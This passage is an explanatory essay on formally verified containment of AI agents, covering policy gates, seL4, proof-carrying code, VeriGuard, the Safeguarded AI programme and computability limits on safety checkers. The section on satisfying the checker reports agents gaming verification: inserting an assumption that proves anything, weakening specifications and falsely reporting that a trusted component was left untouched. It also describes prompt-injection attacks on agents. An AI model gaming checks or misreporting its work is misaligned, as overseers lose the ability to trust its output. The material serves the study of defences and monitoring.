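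In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, which the policy allows. It then copies a confidential inventory into the report and runs the same upload command again. The report now carries the inventory's "sensitive" label, so Tether refuses the second upload. Because the policy is written in Lean, its author can prove by induction that no sequence of abstract actions breaks a rule like the one that blocked this upload.

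The proof starts from the abstract actions, so it doesn't show that Tether translates commands into those actions correctly. The translation is deliberately cautious. If a script reads one file and writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them. The researchers tested the translation on many generated cases, but it remains in the trusted base, along with the kernel, the recording software and the network filter.

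Tether blocked every attack within its scope in two collections of recorded coding runs, and wrongly blocked 2.3 per cent of harmless runs in one and 5.0 per cent in the other. Its scope excludes attacks that break no rule about the flow of data, and attacks through databases or background programs that Tether cannot trace, though it can block all contact with these databases and programs.

### Which rules fit at the boundary

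A gate can enforce a rule only if the rule refers to information available to the gate, namely the action and its details, the event, and the state. Some requirements for the invoice agent are easier to express as such rules than others.

| What the company wants | What a gate can enforce |
|---|---|
| No transfer above €10,000 | Exactly this |
| No more than three emails a day to one supplier | Exactly this, with a counter |
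| Payment only for goods that arrived | Payment only if the warehouse has recorded a delivery |
| No letter that reveals a competitor's prices | No letter written with access to the competitor's file |
| No deceptive email | Nothing equivalent |

The rules about deliveries and prices are useful proxies, but a warehouse record can be wrong, and a letter can contain a price that the agent learned somewhere else. Shivakumar and colleagues give a similar warning about their own labels. If a program marks a report as public after removing the confidential parts, the gate relies on that mark even if the program left some confidential material in.

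Whether an email is deceptive depends on what its words mean, what is true and what the reader will conclude. Limiting the agent to approved templates would remove most opportunities for deception, but also most of its freedom to write. Without templates, the company has to rely on fallible checks of each claim.

### seL4, a verified kernel

The gate's proof assumes that the operating system runs the gate's code unaltered and keeps the agent out of the gate's memory, which is optimistic for most systems. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, notes that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code and must contain thousands of faults. The seL4 kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines. It controls memory, processor time and communication between programs, and leaves everything else, including files and networking, to separate programs that it isolates from one another.

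The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes several connected proofs. The functional correctness proof shows that the C code does exactly what its specification describes. The binary correctness proof extends this to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The security proofs show that, if the system is set up correctly, a program cannot read or change another program's data or interfere with its resources without permission.

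The original proof of functional correctness took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof for each line of code. Heiser writes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about 100 times the work. PocketFlow's proofs needed only AI computing time and a few seconds of checking. But the program is tiny and the properties proved are much simpler, so this doesn't show that AI could verify a whole operating system with as little effort.

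According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, in 2026 the company Proofcraft completed seL4's confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, the last major type of Arm processor without one. It also proved functional correctness on RISC-V, an open processor design, for a version of seL4 that limits how much processor time each program gets.

The proofs still don't cover the computers most agents run on. They apply only to a single processor core, and for Intel-type processors, the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists only functional correctness, without support for virtual machines. A typical cloud server has many cores and runs many virtual machines.

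Amazon has moved closer to that setting. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes a small program beneath Amazon's cloud hypervisor that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. Its machine-checked models and proofs run to about 260,000 lines. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi announced that the program now runs on all of Amazon's servers with Graviton5 processors. Mulligan wrote that the proof covered all operations, but Saidi later described it more narrowly, as covering the operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine.

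### Faults in the assumptions

The seL4 Foundation reports no functional defects in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code. Its *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs leave out, including about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, the handling of the processor's fast memory, and devices that can write to memory directly.

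These assumptions can fail. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) describes a fix for a critical fault that let a program with enough permissions crash the whole system. The fault was in all previous versions. It affected even verified configurations because the proof had assumed that the code for managing fast memory was correct. The next major release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover, and Anthropic reported several of the problems. The published list of assumptions makes such audits easier because auditors can concentrate on a few thousand lines instead of the whole kernel.

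Timing is a larger gap. The confidentiality proof covers information that one program might leave in the kernel's memory for another to find, but not information conveyed by how long operations take. Programs can therefore still use the traces they leave in a shared processor as a covert channel.

According to Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (2026), closing this channel requires the kernel to do one of two things for each shared part of the processor. It must either give each program its own portion, or wipe the part and then wait until a fixed time before running the next program. Without the wait, the time taken to wipe the part could carry information. On the Intel-type and Arm processors that researchers examined, software had no way to wipe some of these parts, so no kernel could close the channel completely. Sison's group has worked with ETH Zürich on a RISC-V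 processor with the missing functions and is now trying to prove that seL4 can use them to prevent such leaks. Guillotine's separate cores avoid some of this sharing.

Sison describes another gap between the kernel and the programs that run on it. The kernel's manual explains in English what each call does, but nobody has fully proved that the formal specification matches those explanations. The match is hardest to prove for calls in which a program waits for another program to act. A gate that waits for the agent's next request would probably use such a call, so its proof could not yet rely entirely on seL4's proofs. Sison reports that the proofs for some important cases are almost complete.

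### An oracle box in machine code

A proof about a very small container can cover lower layers of the system. Kumar (2019), in *Verification / Security / Containment*, presented a verified box for a counterfactual Oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. The Oracle's task was to find numbers p and q whose product is a given n.

The box's specification is only a few lines long. The box takes the question, the Oracle's answer and a random character. If it can't read one of them, it prints an error message and gives no reward. Otherwise, the random character selects one of two outcomes with equal probability. Either the box prints the answer and gives no reward, or it erases the answer and gives a reward of 1 if p × q = n and 0 if not. Kumar used CakeML to produce an implementation for ordinary x86 processors, with a theorem about the machine code itself.

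That theorem depends on a correct description of the processor. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) designed and verified a simple processor called Silver. They ran the CakeML compiler on it, using a programmable chip, and proved the combination correct down to the circuit design.

| System | Lowest level the proof reaches | What people must trust below that level |
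|---|---|---|
| PocketFlow | Dafny program | Dafny's compiler, Python, the operating system, the hardware |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Rust program | The Rust compiler, the hardware |
| seL4 | C program, or machine code on some processors | The hardware |
| Kumar's oracle box | x86 machine code | The loading of the code, the processor |
| CakeML compiler on Silver | Circuit design | The tools that turn the design into a circuit, the external memory |

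A deeper proof doesn't improve the specification. The one Kumar printed requires only that p × q = n, so an Oracle asked to factorise 15 could answer "1 and 15" and earn the full reward without factorising anything. The verified machine code would give that reward and still meet its specification. To prevent this, the specification would also have to require that p and q both be greater than 1.

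## Can an AI be made to prove that its output is safe?

Kumar's box could check an answer by multiplying two numbers, but most useful outputs have no such quick test. If an AI produces a program, nobody can run it on every possible input to see whether it is safe. The AI's owner could instead require the AI to supply a proof that the program is safe, and have software outside the AI check the proof before releasing anything. This scheme needs a separate proof for every output, whereas a verified gate needs only one proof, about the gate itself.

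### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted to let users install their own programs inside an operating system's kernel, where a faulty program can damage the whole machine. Their method, proof-carrying code, divides the work between a producer, who writes the program, and a receiver, who runs it:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy.
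2. The producer writes a program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiver's software works out from the program what the proof has to establish, and checks that it does so.
4. If the proof passes, the program runs without any further checks. Otherwise the receiver rejects it.

In one of their examples, a kernel keeps a table in which each user has an entry with a tag and, eight bytes further on, some data. A user's program may read both, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. With r as the address of the tag, the program can rely on this:

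readable(r) ∧ readable(r + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r + 8))

The receiver's software goes through the program from the last instruction to the first and collects a condition for each read or write. If the program tests the tag before it writes, the condition for writing is "tag ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r + 8)", which follows from the policy. If it writes without testing, the condition is "writable(r + 8)", which doesn't follow from the policy, so no valid proof exists.

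Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network data an application receives. They wrote several filters by hand in the processor's own instructions and generated the proofs automatically. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was needed only once, when the filter was installed. The filters ran faster than filters made safe by three established methods.

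The receiver doesn't need to trust the producer, or even know who it is. Altering the program changes what the proof has to establish, so the old proof fails unless the altered program is also safe. This makes the method attractive for AI, because the producer can be careless, hostile or far more intelligent than the receiver.

It also helps that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. An example from Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, has two statements, x and y, and four conditions:

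1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A proof that they cannot all be true takes two steps. First, x must be true, because if it were false, condition 1 would require y and condition 2 would forbid it. But if x is true, condition 3 requires y and condition 4 forbids it. Each step names the conditions it uses, so a checker only has to look them up. With 100 statements there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and finding the right steps could be very hard, but the checker would still only have to follow the references.

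### A box that releases only proven programs

A prototype called formal confinement applies this idea to an AI in a box. The user writes a precondition, which describes the situation before the program runs, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true afterwards. The AI must supply a program and a proof that the postcondition follows. Lean, the proof checker that Agenra and Tether also use, checks the proof. If Lean accepts it, the box releases the program; otherwise the user gets nothing.

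For a daily payment limit of €10,000, let s be the total paid so far today and a the next bill. The AI might submit this program, with the precondition on the left and the postcondition on the right:

{s ≤ 10,000} if s + a ≤ 10,000 then s := s + a {s ≤ 10,000}

The proof is the same two-case argument as for the gate's payment limit.

The prototype accepts only programs in Imp, a tiny language that can only calculate with variables. An Imp program cannot open a file, use a network or call another program, so it satisfies Lampson's rules almost automatically, but it also can't do much for its user. The AI can still hide information in its choice among the programs that meet the conditions, unless the user also demands a proof that the answer is unique.

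The developers measured how much more work it took the AI to supply a proof once it had written the program, and found a ratio of between 1.5 and 4.2. That is low by the standards of formal verification, but the programs were toy examples.

### Proofs written by AI

In 1996, Necula and Lee considered the difficulty of generating proofs automatically one of the most serious obstacles to their method. In 2009, the first proof of seL4 still took 11 person-years. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to remove this obstacle soon, noting that AI programs had proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in the Metamath collection in 2020 and 82.6 per cent in 2022.

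In Philipp's project, AI agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, wrote 44,653 lines of definitions and proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle and 87,245 lines of verified Rust. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs.

The agents built checkers for solvers, which are programs that decide whether a set of conditions like the four above can all be true at once. Security engineers use solvers to show, for example, that no sequence of steps leads to a break-in. Program verifiers also rely on solvers. But solvers sometimes give wrong answers, and Philipp found such errors in five solvers. Verus, a verifier for Rust, had sent its solver 3,726 queries while verifying 20 programs. The new checkers confirmed every answer in about 22 minutes on a laptop.

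Three of those 20 programs were the checkers themselves, and the other 17 were examples that Philipp or an agent had written. The result therefore shows that AI can produce a large verified system, but not how well it would do with other people's code. Philipp mentions a project in which agents are already working on such code. They write proofs for cryptographic programs in Microsoft's SymCrypt library, and Lean checks the proofs.

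Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, assigns most of the proving to AI agents. Once proofs are easy to produce, the result depends on the specifications and assumptions, so people concentrate on those.

### Satisfying the checker without doing the job

An AI that earns a reward for every accepted proof has a reason to look for easier ways to get one accepted. According to Philipp, a model in a project called AlphaVerus learned to insert an assumption from which anything follows. In another project, AutoVerus, filters rejected 12 per cent of the proposed proofs as unsafe. Philipp designed the new system on the assumption that any agent might do such things, whether by mistake or on purpose, and gave each kind of problem its own safeguard:

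| What an agent might do | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Weaken the specification until it demands almost nothing | A person and independent agents review it, and software then blocks changes |
| Leave a step of the proof as an assumption | A tool compares all such assumptions with a published list |
| Exploit an error in a checker | Most kinds of proof have two checkers, built separately |
| Report a success that no check supports | Another agent repeats every check from the beginning |

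Philipp then planted 61 defects to test the safeguards. The checkers and related translation tests stopped all 44 false proofs and mistranslations. The other 17 defects targeted the surrounding rules, such as the ban on changing specifications, and 14 of them got through. After Philipp fixed the gaps, the system stopped all 17, but the fixes were made with these defects in mind, so a new variant might still succeed.

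This is to be expected, because the checkers had been proved correct, while the tools that enforced the rules were ordinary software. These tools also ran with the same permissions as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. Philipp leaves it to future work to move the tools out of the agents' reach, which a sandbox could do.

Other episodes from the project give reason to distrust agents' reports on their own work. One agent, playing an attacker, changed a trusted part of the program and then reported that it had created nothing. In another case, a specification failed four of six independent reviews, although the agents' own tests had fully passed every time. The reviewing agents all came from the same model family as the agents they reviewed, so they may share blind spots.

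In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with ARIA, the research agency that funds the British programme, David Dalrymple said that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to fool than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Philipp's results support this claim about the checker, but they also include a gap in a specification, which no checker can fix. The specification for one of the checkers requires only that it never accept a false proof, so a checker that secretly rejected some valid proofs or copied its input to an outsider would still meet it.

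### A payment limit met by paying the wrong supplier

Suppose a company owes Norwell Paper €9,500 and lets its invoice agent make payments only if the agent proves that the day's total will not exceed €10,000. The agent proposes to send the €9,500 to Halden Print, a supplier the company owes nothing. Its proof is a single line, 9,500 ≤ 10,000, and any correct checker will accept it.

The company can add conditions, but each leaves something open:

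| The agent must also prove that | A bad payment that would still pass |
|---|---|
| nothing more (only the limit applies) | €9,500 to a fraudster |
| the account is on the supplier list | €9,500 to Halden Print |
| the payee and amount match an open order | €9,500 to Norwell for paper that never arrived |
| the warehouse has recorded the delivery | €9,500 to Norwell after a clerk ticked off the wrong delivery |

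An agent that pays nobody satisfies every row, so the company also needs a condition that every valid invoice gets paid on time.

The upper rows of the table describe faults in the specification, which left out something the company wanted and that a more careful author could have included. In the last row, the specification states the right requirement but relies on a record that is wrong. No extra condition on the company's data can fix this, because a proof about the data cannot establish what is actually on the warehouse floor.

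The first proof was still useful because it meant the company could lose no more than €10,000 that day, no matter how the agent was misled. The danger is that somebody takes "proven safe" on the agent's payment to mean more than "within the limit".

### VeriGuard, where the AI also drafts the rules

Few companies employ anyone who can write conditions like these in a formal language. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, let a language model do it. The user describes a rule in ordinary words, and the system turns it into a policy before the agent starts work:

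1. *Draft.* A model writes a short Python program that allows or refuses actions, and a separate set of formal conditions that the program must meet.
2. *Clarify.* It looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. For a €10,000 limit, it might ask whether the limit applies to each payment or to the whole day. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible reading itself.
3. *Test.* It writes test cases and corrects the program until the program passes them or the system reaches a set number of attempts.
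4. *Prove.* A verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the program meets the conditions. If it fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

While the agent works, the finished program examines each action before it happens.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents in fields such as finance and commerce. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, 51.9 per cent of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed 42.1 per cent of its tasks. With VeriGuard, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 63.3 per cent of its tasks. No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 with VeriGuard either, but its task completion fell slightly, from 89.0 per cent without a defence to 85.1 per cent.

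The proofs contributed little to stopping the attacks. A simpler defence, in which a language model judged whether each action broke the rules, also stopped all of them. When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the attack success rate fell to zero before they added formal verification. VeriGuard did, however, interfere less with legitimate work than the simpler defence. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the simpler defence let the agent complete only 40.2 per cent of its tasks.

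How the system responds to a violation also matters. When it stopped the whole task, no attack succeeded, but the agent finished nothing. When it only warned the agent and asked for a new plan, 11.9 per cent of attacks succeeded. Blocking the suspicious tool call and explaining the problem to the agent worked best.

One weakness is that the proven program relies on a language model to extract the exact values it needs, such as an account number, from the agent's text. If planted text leads that model to report Norwell's account number when the payment is going elsewhere, the program will correctly approve the number it was given. The model is therefore part of the trusted base, but it would not be if the system executed the same values it had checked.

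Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also write the wrong conditions, so the user has to check them. Many users will find this hard, since they rely on VeriGuard to write conditions they can't write themselves.

### From programs to the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof-carrying code to nearly everything a dangerous AI might use. Secure hardware would act only after checking a proof that the action follows a set of rules, which they call a provable contract. Processors would run only programs with proofs of compliance, drones would fly only with a proof of safety, and machines that make DNA would reject any order without one. Further rules would govern who may change a contract, for example by requiring a vote. These checks would then stop a terrorist at every stage of using AI to build and release a virus.

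In "Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI", Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that a superhuman AI can be controlled with certainty only if it is built to provably meet human specifications, and that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". They doubt that anyone will prove much about neural networks, because they consider them too messy. Under their proposal, neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI would rewrite these as ordinary programs with proofs that they meet the specifications. People, with help from AI, would still decide what the specifications require.

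A related approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

The proof usually concerns a probability, because few things outside a computer are certain. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for the British programme, asks for a limit that holds in every situation within a large and possibly infinite set. If I is the set of situations and p the highest acceptable risk, the proof must establish that

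P(harm | C) ≤ p for every C in I.

No finite set of tests can establish this.

### When the model of the world is wrong

The main objection to these proposals is that a proof about a model applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate. Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA machine would need a formal definition of harmful DNA, and nobody can write a complete one without knowing far more biology than we do now. Even their easier examples have this problem. They say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a fraudster who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so the break-in would not violate the specification.

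A proof can show that something is impossible only within the model it uses. Necula and Lee had a very favourable case because they only had to model a processor that engineers had designed and documented. They still left out its fast memory, its timing and how it handles interruptions, because a full description would have been extremely complex and hard to trust. These omissions did not invalidate their proofs about which memory a program can use, but the proofs could not have ruled out information leaking through timing.

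The objection can be put in numbers. Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to ε if the model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters is δ. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the total is just over one in a hundred. A better proof that reduced ε to one in a billion would hardly change the total. The company would gain much more by improving the model, but no proof can establish the value of δ.

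Supporters of these schemes have several replies to this problem. One is that the model need not be exactly right. Suppose the invoice agent can also order supplies on Monday that the company pays for on Friday. The company has €5,000 in the bank and expects its customers to pay €30,000 during the week, and the agent has to prove that the account will not be overdrawn. If the model relies on the forecast, the agent can order up to €35,000 worth of supplies. If the model is more cautious and assumes that customers may pay anything from €20,000 to €40,000, the agent can order only €25,000 worth, but the proof still holds in a fairly bad week. Dalrymple's set of situations involves the same trade-off, since a wider set is more likely to include what really happens but leaves the AI free to do less.

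Another reply is to keep checking the model against events, and Ammann's plan includes this as an additional layer of defence. If customers have paid only €3,000 by Thursday, when the cautious model predicted at least €12,000, the software can stop further orders and alert someone. It can't take back goods that have already arrived. For physical systems, Ammann describes a monitor that can hand control to a simpler backup controller, with a proof covering the combined system. Monitoring protects against errors that become visible while there is still time to act.

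Dalrymple also wanted people to audit the models, so the language for writing them had to be readable as well as mathematically exact. Auditors can catch a stated assumption that is wrong, but they are less likely to notice a possibility the model leaves out, such as that an attacker has taken over a supplier's email account.

The most convincing reply is to start with systems that can be modelled almost completely. Software that receives messages from a network takes strings of bytes as input, and a specification can cover every possible string. A model of a power grid also has to account for weather, ageing equipment and people. Proofs about software are therefore likely to be dependable long before proofs about a grid, and it is hard to see when a proof that a plan is safe for society would be dependable.

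### Safeguarded AI and its change of plan

ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set out in 2024 to build a working example of these ideas. Dalrymple's plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would model the consequences of another AI's actions and keep them within agreed limits. AI would help experts write the models and search for the proofs, and a verified checker would examine the results. Unlike Tegmark and Omohundro, Dalrymple wanted the final product to be a neural network, trained so that proofs about it would be feasible.

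The plan also had a political aim. Dalrymple thought countries would have good reason to agree to use advanced AI only in this form if it could deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI and make the world safe enough for superhuman AI within 15 years.

Dalrymple named three things that sceptics said and planned a demonstration to answer each. By the end of 2026, ARIA had dropped or changed two of them:

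| Sceptics' claim | Planned demonstration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can specify formally what safety means in the real world | A tool with which experts can model things such as power grids and epidemics | Work continues, with a larger budget |
| An AI that provably met such a specification would not be competitive | A trained controller with proven limits that outperforms ordinary ones in simulation | ARIA cancelled this part in late 2025 |
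| Nobody would use such an AI | An organisation that uses one in its daily operations | ARIA dropped the main funding round for physical systems and moved to cybersecurity |

ARIA dropped these demonstrations because AI was improving faster than expected, not because they had failed. Dalrymple explained in the 2025 interview that most of the abilities the £18 million machine-learning project was meant to develop would therefore probably appear anyway, so ARIA spent the money on the tools instead. According to a mid-2026 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original plan also relied on the assumption that dangerous AI might not become openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, also thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

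These reasons are sensible, but they leave the sceptics' second and third claims unanswered. The programme's purpose has also changed, from containing a powerful AI with a gatekeeper to mainly protecting other systems from whatever AI people release. One of Dalrymple's favourite examples is a formally verified firewall for the connections that control power grids and water systems.

Some of the earlier work continues. A team led by the company HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. ARIA's *Funded projects* page still lists several theoretical projects as active, including one at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents, while others have closed. The programme has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027.

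The move to cybersecurity does take the programme to the area where models are most complete, and it has a precedent. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research project in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even aboard a helicopter. By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams on its *Safeguarded AI* page to build security software in eight-week cycles, with machine-checked proofs of the software's main properties and clearly stated assumptions. A separate team will then attack each system. If an attack succeeds despite a valid proof, the builders will know that an assumption was wrong or the specification was incomplete.

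## Can any checker recognise every safe program?

A gate that requires proofs rejects safe programs submitted without one. It is impossible to replace it with a checker that correctly approves or rejects any program without the AI's help, however fast the computer or skilled the builder. The reason is Turing's halting problem, which also rules out a computable standard form for all programs.

### The halting problem

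Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds a number whose square is 49 stops at 7. If it looks for a whole number whose square is 50, it never stops, because 7² is 49 and 8² is 64. These cases are easy, but the halting problem is to find one method that correctly determines whether any program will stop on any input.

Suppose somebody had such a method, a program called D. A programmer could then use D to build another program, G, which takes the text of any program p as its input:

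- If D's answer is that p stops when it receives its own text, G runs forever.
- If D's answer is that p runs forever when it receives its own text, G stops.

When G receives its own text as input, it runs forever if D's answer is "stops" and stops if D's answer is "runs forever". D is wrong either way, so no such D can exist.

If a program eventually stops, running it for long enough will confirm this, but no amount of waiting can confirm that a program runs forever, because it might stop at the next step. A proof can sometimes confirm it, but no method can do so for every program that runs forever. If such a method existed, people could run it alongside any program, and eventually either the program would stop or the method would confirm that it never will. That would solve the halting problem, which has been proved impossible.

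### Solve this puzzle, then pay

Suppose an agent submits a program that searches for a solution to a puzzle and, if it finds one, sends €9,500 to a fraudster. The search itself has no outside effects, so the program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. To approve all the safe programs of this kind and none of the unsafe ones, a checker would have to identify exactly which searches run forever, and no checker can do that. Every checker therefore approves some unsafe programs or fails to approve some safe ones.

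Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, the 1742 claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (28 = 5 + 23, for example). A short program can go through the even numbers in order and make the forbidden payment if it finds one that is not such a sum. Mathematicians have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, so no test of practical length would reveal a payment. But the conjecture is still open, and *Landau's problems through ratios of L-functions* (2026) derives it only by assuming other unproved statements. Until someone proves it, a checker that approves the program may be approving an unsafe one. A proof would show that this program is safe, but every checker would still fail on other programs.

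The same argument works for almost any question about what programs do. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no checker can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. For example, no checker can decide for every program whether it adds up invoices correctly. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes a short proof, which builds a program that solves a puzzle and then behaves like one with the property.

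### What follows for superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this argument to an AI far more intelligent than any human. They assumed that the AI could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible operations harms people. Deciding whether it will do harm is then at least as hard as the halting problem, so they concluded that "the containment problem is incomputable".

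The theorem uses an unusually demanding definition of containment, in which the control strategy must stop the AI whenever its program would harm people and allow it to act otherwise. A box that let nothing out would protect everyone but fail this definition, because it would also block harmless actions. The theorem therefore rules out a strategy that perfectly separates harmful programs from harmless ones, but it doesn't rule out one that prevents harm by blocking some harmless programs too.

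The 2016 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* called containment impossible in principle. The published version refers to "total containment" and adds that approximate methods could at best reach an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". That is right if refusing a harmless program counts as an error. A checker can still refuse every harmful program, but it will also refuse some harmless ones.

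CSER, a research centre in Cambridge that studies existential risks, replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had considered restricted programs but thought them useless for this purpose, because problems such as epidemics and climate change seem to require a general-purpose machine.

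CSER is right about what the theorem covers. It is less clear whether a superintelligence could do without arbitrary programs, but containment doesn't always depend on the answer. If a gate checks only the payments that leave the sandbox, the invoice agent could search for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture inside it without anyone needing to predict the result. The objection from Alfonseca and colleagues is stronger when the AI's useful output is a program.

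### Which rules evidence can settle

Pérez-Acle considers a gate that reads programs written by an AI and must back each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. Whether such evidence always exists depends on the rule:

| Rule | Can the gate confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
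| Publish the same thing whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program makes a forbidden payment, the step number at which it does so is enough to prove it, because anyone can run the program to that step and check. No comparable kind of evidence covers every program that never makes the payment.

Confidentiality is harder to check because a program can leak a secret by publishing nothing. Suppose a program holds one secret bit. If the bit is 0, it publishes "paid" at once. If the bit is 1, it publishes "paid" only after solving a puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, the program publishes "paid" when the bit is 0 and nothing when it is 1, so the output reveals the bit. To confirm this leak, the gate would have to confirm that the puzzle has no solution. Many leaks are easier to confirm, such as a program that prints the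 secret, but no method confirms them all. Pérez-Acle's definition does not cover leaks through timing, because it leaves out how long the program takes to publish.

If a program must answer every request, one that solves a puzzle before answering anyone breaks the rule exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so confirming the violation means proving that no solution exists. Compliance is no easier to confirm. Another program might respond to request number n by working on the puzzle for n steps and answering only if it has not found a solution by then. This program answers every request exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

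In general, the gate can confirm that a program follows a rule about visible behaviour only if a finite record can show that the program has complied and nothing it does later can change that. Pérez-Acle therefore advises requiring a visible action. "File an audit record before making any payment" is such a requirement, unlike "never make an improper payment".

Adding more rules doesn't enable a reliable rulebook to recognise every safe program. For every reliable rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about the same length that the rulebook misses. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. Approval would therefore be a mistake, so a reliable rulebook never gives it, and the program never performs the forbidden action. A person who follows this argument can add the program to the rulebook, but the longer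 rulebook will miss another one. A trained AI model used as a checker must likewise either make mistakes or leave some programs undecided.

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) finds a similar limit by measuring the length of each case's shortest description. No fixed verifier that avoids false approvals can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity. Hasan sees this as a reason to ask for a separate proof in each case.

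### What a time limit changes

If the gate ends every program after T steps, it can check any of these rules for that period, given a limited number of requests. It runs the program in a sandbox for T steps and looks at the result. A checker that only reads the program's text might reach the answer sooner.

Pérez-Acle proves that, in the worst case, a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than running the program for the whole period. A program can run the checker on its own text, then pay the fraudster if the verdict is "safe" and do nothing if it is "unsafe". The verdict is wrong whenever the program has time left to act on it, so a checker that is always right needs a number of steps roughly proportional to T on this program. In a demonstration with eight checkers and limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, only the checker that ran the program for the whole period was right about the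 program written against it, and one that stopped halfway was wrong every time.

Real computers have finite memory, so in theory a checker could decide every question about them. But in the worst case, the time needed grows with the number of states the memory can be in. A program with only 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion states a second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years.

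### Tests on 2.2 million random programs

These proofs rely on programs designed to defeat a checker. To see how often ordinary programs are hard to check, Pérez-Acle generated 200,000 random programs at each of 11 lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, and ran them for a limited number of steps. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2 per cent, a 16-step test 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test 0.2 per cent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any program length.

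However long it ran, the confidentiality test wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of compliant programs, depending on program length. These programs publish the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one run is always ahead when the test ends.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". The numbers support this for random programs, but they exclude programs whose behaviour the analysis could not determine, which may include the hardest ones. They offer little reassurance against a hostile AI, which can choose what to submit. The Goldbach program passed every test up to a million steps.

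### Refusing what the gate cannot verify

A company doesn't need a verdict on every possible program. Let P be the set of permitted programs, O those among them that the company must be able to run, and A those that the gate admits. The gate does its job if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The gate then admits everything the company needs and nothing forbidden. Pérez-Acle's admission theorem states when this is possible. Let O be the programs the company needs and P the safe programs. A gate that always reaches a decision exists if and only if some set A, containing O and contained in P, has a membership test that always finishes. If the gate may never reach a decision on some programs, it is enough to have a method that eventually confirms every member of A. The task is impossible if the company insists on running every safe program, because O is then the same as P.

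There are several ways to choose A. The gate can analyse each program and reject those it cannot verify, as Linux does with eBPF programs, which extend its kernel. It can require a proof of safety with each program, as in proof-carrying code, though whoever wrote the Goldbach program would then have to prove Goldbach's conjecture. Or it can accept only programs written in a language so limited that checking them is easy.

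### A payment language without loops

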